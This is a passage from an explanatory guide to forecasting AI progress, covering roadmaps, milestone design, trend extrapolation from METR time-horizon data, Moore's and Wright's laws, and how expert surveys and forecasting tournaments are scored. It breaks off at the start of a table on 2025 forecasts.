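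Capability scores do not show how far deployment or transformation has gone. OECD (2026) matched the nine abilities to occupations and found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. The effect on each occupation will also depend on adoption, regulation and how employers reorganise work. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* charts capability, adoption and worker displacement separately. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, few organisations adopt it, and job losses are concentrated in certain sectors.

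### Working backwards from the end state

A profile shows which abilities could improve next, but not which improvements the end state requires. Planners use backcasting to identify those. They imagine that the end state has arrived, ask what must have been in place shortly before, and repeat the question until they reach the present.

Suppose the end state is that AI designs most of the new medicines doctors prescribe in 2040. Those medicines must first pass clinical trials and win regulators' approval. If trials take 10 to 15 years, as Narayanan says, the medicines must enter trials between 2025 and 2030. If few AI-designed medicines have entered trials by 2030, the planner should give up the 2040 date, however capable AI is by then, unless trials have become much faster.

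Planners can use technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that originated at NASA, to describe how mature each component is. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 4, the components work together in a laboratory, and at level 7 a prototype works in its real setting. At level 9, the complete system has worked successfully in actual use.

Readiness levels don't measure cost or adoption, and they depend on where a technology is used. Solar cells powered the satellite Vanguard 1 in 1958, so they reached the top of the scale for use in space decades before they were cheap enough for most power stations.

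A roadmap puts the components in order. *Scenarios and roadmapping*, by Ringland, Ilevbare and colleagues, says that it should show where an organisation is going, where it is now, and how it can get there. The roadmap is a chart with time along the horizontal axis and three layers. The top layer gives the reasons for acting, such as social trends and business goals. The middle layer contains the products or activities that respond to them, and the bottom layer contains the necessary skills, research and money. In the medicine example, the demand for new treatments would go at the top, the AI-designed drugs in the middle, and the laboratories and trial staff at the bottom.

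Planners who work backwards from an end state may follow only one route to it. Ringland and colleagues describe a one-day workshop for the oil company BP that reduced this risk by starting with several scenarios. Sixteen experts from outside BP's usual networks imagined how transport in Europe might develop by 2040. They then identified the emerging technologies that each scenario would need and considered which were important in several scenarios. BP wanted a list of technologies to monitor so that it could tell when events were departing from its assumptions.

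### Two roadmaps and what became of them

From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published its targets and dates in a series of roadmaps, later called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Sharing them made sense because a chipmaker cannot produce smaller transistors until other companies supply suitable light sources, chemicals and measuring equipment, and each supplier needs to know when its product must be ready.

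The chip industry kept up its main trend, with computing power doubling roughly every two years for five decades. Hobbs and colleagues use this as their historical example of continued progress. But the industry missed other targets. The 2001 edition of its roadmap projected that processors would run at about 11 gigahertz by 2010, but most still ran below 4 gigahertz that year because faster chips produced too much heat. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead. Later editions projected that factories would start using silicon wafers 450 millimetres wide in 2012, but the industry eventually dropped the idea.

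*Productive Nanosystems* (2007), from Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute, applied the same method to a technology that barely existed. The end state was manufacturing by tiny machines that put every atom in its intended place. Researchers could already arrange atoms on a surface with a microscope tip and design DNA molecules that folded into chosen shapes. The editors expected the two approaches to converge, and set out the following levels.

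| Level | Planned advance | Atoms in a typical product | Window, counted from 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | Frameworks of DNA, protein and other parts that assemble themselves | 10 million | 2009–2017 |
| Level 1 | Artificial nanoscale machines that build polymers | 100 million | 2012–2022 |
| Level 2 | Nanoscale machines that build solids | 1 billion | 2017–2032 |
| Level 3 | Arrays of such machines, whose products are as complex as ordinary goods of 2007 | 10 billion | 2022–2037 |

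Researchers have reached some of the early steps. By 2017 a group in Munich had assembled DNA structures of roughly 100 million atoms, which met the size target for Level 1 five years before the end of its window. But artificial machines that build polymers exist only as simple laboratory demonstrations, and no group has announced a Level 2 machine.

K. Eric Drexler, one of the roadmap's editors, had made a bolder forecast in 1986: molecular assemblers, roughly fast 3-D printers with atomic precision, within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, which discusses what went wrong. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* describes slow, incremental progress since chemists first tried to make atom-sized machine parts in the 1980s.

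Progress on the nanosystems roadmap was hard to score because the time windows for its levels overlap and its starting point is unclear. The windows for Levels 1, 2 and 3 all include 2022, so the field would have been on schedule that year whether it had just reached Level 1 or Level 3. The table of levels lists about one million atoms for the DNA structures of 2007, but according to a note elsewhere in the roadmap, researchers could already make objects of 10 million atoms, the target for the next generation.

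Sources also disagree about what counts as atomically precise manufacturing, which makes its intermediate stages hard to identify. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute counted work with microscope tips as an early form. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* excludes such microscopes and folded DNA because they cannot make large objects under programmable control. Under the first definition, several intermediate stages have already been reached, but under GiveWell's, possibly none have.

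The semiconductor roadmap had three advantages. It began with an industry already making chips, its main targets were easy to measure, and sales of each generation helped pay for the next. The nanosystems editors knew that investors would want intermediate milestones with real benefits, and they suggested starting with sensors, catalysts and medicines, which need only small quantities of material. But they admitted that they could say little about later costs and development times without concrete designs. Open Philanthropy says a donor might try to bring about agreement on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible at all.

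The editors also treated a step as necessary even though it had a substitute. They wrote that chipmakers would need atomic precision, probably within 15 years, to keep up with Moore's law, the regular doubling described above. After 2022, chipmakers were still fitting more transistors onto each chip by printing patterns with light rather than placing atoms one by one.

For plans covering the next few years, AI resembles semiconductors, because companies sell each generation of models and researchers can measure the improvement. For longer plans, it is more like nanotechnology in 2007, because people disagree about what the end state is and what it would take to build it. A planner can reasonably date the near stages but should describe the distant ones mainly by what each depends on.

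### Writing a good milestone

A milestone marks a stage with an event that people can recognise. The nanosystems editors avoided drawing a sharp line around "atomically precise" structures. They said agreement on one would be difficult and of little use, and preferred to track size, complexity and the number of defects. These measures suit researchers, who want to know whether they are improving. Planners also need a threshold, because they eventually have to act, and they can choose one that fits the decision.

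A precise milestone can be easy to judge but a poor guide to the wider stage. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The list of problems was fixed in advance, so the experts knew what would count as success. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in autumn 2026, but this was little help in predicting when AI would change most people's work.

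Sarma and colleagues note a related problem with forecasting websites, which have to replace "AGI" with conditions that someone can check. Narrow conditions are usually easier to meet than the broad idea, so the forecast dates are probably too early. A planner can reduce this problem by writing several milestones for each stage, including at least one for deployment and one for transformation.

Before adopting a milestone, a planner should check that it:

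- concerns only one of capability, deployment and transformation;
- gives a number and a date;
- says how much human help the technology may have, what it may cost and how often it must succeed;
- names the judge and the evidence, which outsiders should be able to see;
- could clearly fail to happen, unlike a forecast that something is "possible";
- would still matter if the technology took a different route;
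- would change somebody's decision.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise slow forecasts once AI can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects". The idea is good, but as a milestone it is badly worded. It does not say how many weeks the projects should last, how many the AI must finish, or whether a person may correct it along the way. A company could announce one impressive project, and a critic could answer with one failure. A better version would be:

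> By 31 December 2028, one AI system completes at least 16 of 20 software projects that would each take a skilled engineer three to five weeks. It works from a two-page brief without human help and costs no more than the engineer would. An independent evaluator chooses the projects, keeps them secret until the test and publishes the results. Engineers who do not know who wrote the software decide whether it meets the brief.

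This milestone covers capability only. For deployment, the planner could add the share of software companies that regularly give AI projects of this length.

The number of projects matters because an unreliable system can pass a short test by luck. If an AI succeeds at half of such projects, and its results are independent, it has a 19% chance of completing at least four out of five and about a 0.6% chance of completing at least 16 out of 20.

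## Estimating the pace from measured trends

The software milestone above has a deadline of 31 December 2028, but no justification for that date yet. Planners often choose such dates by extrapolation, which means measuring how fast a technology has been improving and assuming it will keep improving at that rate. This takes four steps.

### From measurements to a growth rate

The planner begins by choosing a measure, which should keep the same definition for years, have room left to rise, and matter to the decision. Some forecasters use how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

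METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled professional two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would.

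The next step is to take logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. In base 2, an increase of 1 is one doubling. The horizons below are for four leading models of 2025 and come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings since the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 | 0 |
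| o3 | 16 April | 121 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 | 2.4 |

The planner then fits a line through the points. The usual method, least squares, gives a slope of 0.25 doublings a month, or one doubling every four months.

The last step is to state the error. Four points that don't lie exactly on a line give only a rough estimate of its slope, and the 95% range for the doubling time here is about 2 to 23 months. With more models and data going back to 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), with a range of 107 to 161 days.

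That range does not account for the choice of starting year. METR's doubling time was 196 days for the period from 2019, but 89 days for models released since 2024. A planner should therefore try more than one period and report which period each rate comes from.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart to Moore's. In 1975 Moore changed the expected doubling time to two years. People now use "Moore's law" for any steady exponential improvement over time:

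> y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here y₀ is the starting level, t is the time since the start and D is the doubling time. For a cost that halves every D years, the exponent becomes −t/D.

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost depends on experience, not on the calendar:

> c(x) = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−w)

In this formula x is the total number of units ever produced, c₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and w measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

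Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20% and the total grows by 30% a year. Costs then fall by about 8% a year, and Moore's law fits the record perfectly. If growth in the total then slows to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by only 3% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 8%.

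A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology needs to know whether its costs follow Wright's law or Moore's law. Buying more brings costs down sooner under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law, where costs fall over time regardless of how much it buys. The government can rarely tell from historical data which law applies, because cheaper products sell better, so falling costs can cause higher production as well as result from it.

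### How well the laws have forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four other formulas on the costs and production of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which meant picking a past year for each technology, fitting the formulas to the data available by then, and comparing the forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law forecast costs best, but Moore's law was close behind. Production had usually grown exponentially, so the two were hard to tell apart.

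Farmer and Lafond (2016) asked how far wrong such forecasts go, in *How predictable is technological progress?* They modelled the logarithm of cost as changing each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and checked the model against 53 technologies. In its simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

> σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the average. The first term, τ, comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second comes from error in the estimated average, which adds up every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, error in the estimated average contributes more uncertainty than future shocks do.

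Suppose yearly shocks are typically 15% and the planner has 20 years of data. Two times in three, a forecast for next year should be right to within a factor of about 1.2. For ten years ahead the factor is 1.8, so a cost forecast of $100 means a range of roughly $56 to $180. With only five years of data, the factor at ten years rises to 2.3. Real errors are larger, since a surprisingly good year is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this would raise the factor of 1.8 to about 2.2.

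These results apply to technologies that are already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. A planner in 2007 could not have used their formula for atomically precise manufacturing, which had no cost record to extrapolate.

Forecasters can underestimate progress when they ignore a trend, as they did with solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models used to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

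Over ten years, the average projection would have left solar costs at 77% of their 2010 level, and even a 6% annual fall would have left them at 54%. They actually fell to about 20%. Solar panels had been getting cheaper by roughly 10% a year since 1980, and continuing that trend would have given a forecast of 35%, which was still too high but much closer.

Many of these models set a minimum cost for solar power or limited how fast it could spread. Either assumption might have been right, but modellers needed evidence strong enough to outweigh the record of the previous thirty years. People who expect a trend to slow should be able to say what will slow it. Someone who expects AI to stay at an intermediate level, for example, should be able to name the barrier.

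### From 27 hours to a working month

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A planner could use these figures to estimate when AI will complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours.

The target is 6.2 times the current level (167 ÷ 27), or 2.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, reaching it would take about 9 months, until late summer 2027. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 7 months, it would take 18 months, until May 2028.

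The milestone of 16 projects out of 20 is harder, because it requires an 80% success rate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, the target is about five doublings away. Models would reach it in May 2028 at the faster rate and in October 2029 at the slower one. The deadline at the end of 2028 falls between these dates, so it is reasonable for a milestone meant to distinguish fast progress from slow.

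METR based the 27-hour figure on newer and harder tasks than it used for its earlier estimates, so the two are not directly comparable. It had to add these tasks because the old set contained too few long ones. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would have taken a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

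Changing the tasks can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. When METR revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

Comparing Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025 with the 27 hours of a year later gives 2.3 doublings in twelve months, or one every five months. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, this comparison understates the pace. It is safer to estimate the growth rate from a single set of tasks and use the 27 hours only as a starting level.

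The starting level is less certain than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 10% error in the doubling time would shift the nine-month estimate by about one month, and a 2.3-fold error in the starting level would shift it by more than four months.

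According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecast published early in 2026 started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40. Soon afterwards, an unexpectedly high estimate for the next model led the forecaster to conclude that 24 hours was too low. The 27 hours reported in November is within the range and close to the median, though the change of tasks makes the forecast hard to score properly.

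Horizons are also much shorter in everyday work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon for this work was therefore probably under four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these figures to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

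The evidence is strong for a difference in level but mixed on growth. According to the essay, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew slowly from June to October. But the agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

METR's update also included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. The date in the working-month estimate therefore applies to well-specified software tasks, not to research or management.

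### S-curves, inputs and saturated measures

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, and many technologies follow an S-curve, with slow early growth, a steep middle and a levelling off. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

> y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the curve rises, and t₀ is when it reaches half the ceiling. Processor speed flattened this way in the 2000s, far below the semiconductor roadmap's projections, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

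An S-curve is hard to recognise early because it starts out close to an exponential curve. It is only 10% below that exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below at half the ceiling. METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a 10% gap would not be detectable and even a 50% gap might be missed.

METR does not fit a logistic curve to time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any ceiling calculated from the curve, but a ceiling may still exist, and planners have to look for one in the things that progress depends on.

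Much of AI's progress has come from inputs that cannot keep growing at their recent rates. Hobbs and colleagues report that each year since 2010, the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled and training data has grown by a factor of 2.6. They describe the "scaling laws" that link these inputs to performance as consistent past trends, not fixed rules.

If computing power quadrupled every year for five more years, it would grow by a factor of about 1,000. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run using 1,000 times as much computing power as a $1 billion run today would then cost about $180 billion. Few companies could pay for that, so either growth in computing power would slow or researchers would have to find ways to use less of it.

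Rapid growth in one input can also speed up progress temporarily. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests this explanation for the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. AI companies had begun to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. At first they used far less computing power for it than for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they could increase the amount very quickly until it caught up. Growth in time horizons would then return to its old rate, with the trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. In that case, the 18-month estimate for a working month would be better than the 9-month one.

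Progress may also seem to stop because a measure saturates, meaning that the best systems score close to its maximum. A model that scores 97% can gain at most three more points, however much it improves. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

The time horizon has no maximum score, but estimates of it become less precise as models improve. When a model succeeds at almost every task, METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an early 2026 estimate of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes over a year.

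### Telling a break from noise

Sometimes the growth rate itself seems to change. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

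Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

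A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, as a commenter objects in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion of an earlier break. The planner therefore has to test whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. One way is to generate thousands of artificial records from a straight line with the same scatter, find the best-fitting bend in each, and count how often it is as sharp as the real one.

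A planner needs to repeat the search for the best break date in every artificial record, because trying several dates raises the chance of a false positive. If a planner tries ten dates, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significant when nothing has changed, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 40%.

OpenAI's figures cover only nine months after the apparent break, so the new slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Even a fourfold speed-up is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone.

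A trend can also appear to change because the way it is measured has changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the switch would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026. The old slope would then be too shallow, making the ratio of seven too high. However, a change in 2024 could not by itself explain a steep fall in 2026.

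Next, the planner should check whether other measures changed at the same time. According to Techkoll, two indexes that combine many AI tests, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR suggests that OpenAI's models had been improving by making better use of the text they write while working on a problem, which raises test scores without lowering the loss.

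Results from earlier OpenAI models support this explanation. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The break in 2026 is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but weak evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up.

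Even when several measures change together, one company may be responsible. The leading score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two other measures also accelerated around that time, but a single straight line best fitted a fourth, which was based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 break in the trend was OpenAI's. Anthropic had a similar break in late 2025. Each company had doubled its pace once, but someone who looked only at the leading score might count two doublings and conclude that progress was now four times as fast.

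METR's separate study of Anthropic also found a break around October 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Whether a break in a trend will last depends on its cause. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in pretraining mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in small part to AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that account, the pace should be averaged over the slow and fast periods together. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 about three and a half years later, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in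 about another year and a half.

Later models can help distinguish between these explanations. Six months after a model with a loss of 0.76, the new rate implies a loss of 0.68, the long-run average implies 0.74, and the old rate implies 0.75. The last two values are too close to tell apart, but a loss near 0.68 would be hard to explain as the end of a backlog.

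## Asking experts and forecasters

Past trends can suggest when AI will complete month-long software projects, but there is no series of past cases from which to predict when a government will first block the release of an AI model. That depends on politics, law and what future models can do. People who know these subjects can weigh them and give a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Before relying on such figures, a planner should know how the organiser collected them and how often similar judgements have been right.

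### Surveys, Delphi studies and tournaments

A survey takes the least work, because each person answers once, alone, and the organiser combines the answers. Large surveys of AI researchers ask each person for three years, each with the probability that a milestone will be reached by then. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. If three experts think a milestone is 50% likely by 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively, the median of those dates is 2040 and the mean is 2057, so anyone reporting the result has to state which one they used.

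RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer questions anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. One panellist might give a 5% chance that a government will block an AI model by 2030, then learn from another's comment that new EU enforcement powers take effect in August 2026, and raise the estimate to 30%. Anonymity helps panellists change their minds and makes a famous member less likely to dominate.

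IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The 10% figure is hard to interpret because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the second threshold is much lower. The experts also did not agree on priorities after the three rounds. Only 27% put the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three.

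As with *Common Ground*, agreement among Delphi panellists is weaker evidence than it looks because they have read one another's reasons.

A forecasting tournament takes the most time and effort. Participants give probabilities on many precisely worded questions, often debate them, and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The organiser has to write questions whose answers can be checked, keep people involved for months, and then wait for the outcomes. In return, the planner gets a record of who was right. Earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, identified "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records who are usually not specialists in the subject.

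### How to score a probability

Most tournaments use the Brier score:

> (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Exaggerating to 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

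One poor forecast can heavily affect an average score. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models in several categories during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have earned. The weapons forecast accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total, and three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

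Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If only 12% of the listed events happen, someone who says 0% every time scores 0.12 without knowing anything. A planner should therefore compare forecasters with a simple rule that answers the same questions.

### Forecasts over decades

Checking old forecasts is one way to find out how well experts predict the distant future. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, though about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct.

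Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts on nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods did best overall, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The forecast dates were too early about as often as too late, so a planner cannot correct expert dates by adding a few years.

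Old forecasts are often too vague to score reliably. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no margin of error, so it is unclear whether to count it as a success.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, avoided much of this problem because they had collected numerical probabilities in advance. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. The table gives average Brier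 scores.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

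Specialists and other forecasters both predicted change over 25 years more accurately than if they had assumed that nothing would change. Knowing the subject improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. In the 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

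This evidence is encouraging but limited. The nuclear result rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. Their results may not carry over to AI, which has been fast-moving and turbulent in the 2020s.

Most people in the study also raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer, an error that a planner can check for. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An expert who says 10% for five years and 15% for 25 years should be able to explain why the danger will fade.

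For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss unlikely disasters.

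### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their answers to the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI achievements that later happened.

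| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

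Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individuals did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, and even the median did not clearly beat that rule. The questions favoured the rule because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, a planner who knows the current trend should start from it and ask experts for reasons to depart from it.

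Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations for the misses on AI. The first is that AI may be an exception to the usual pattern in forecasting. Successful forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, while less successful ones reason from big ideas, but in AI a big idea, the scaling laws, may work better. The second is that AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will miss on every test. The four outcomes in the table would then reflect little more than one mistake. That is a fair defence of the 2022 forecasts, but a weaker one for later forecasters, who had seen the earlier misses and could have corrected for them.

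### Forecasts of AI in 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. In a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the actual outcomes. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
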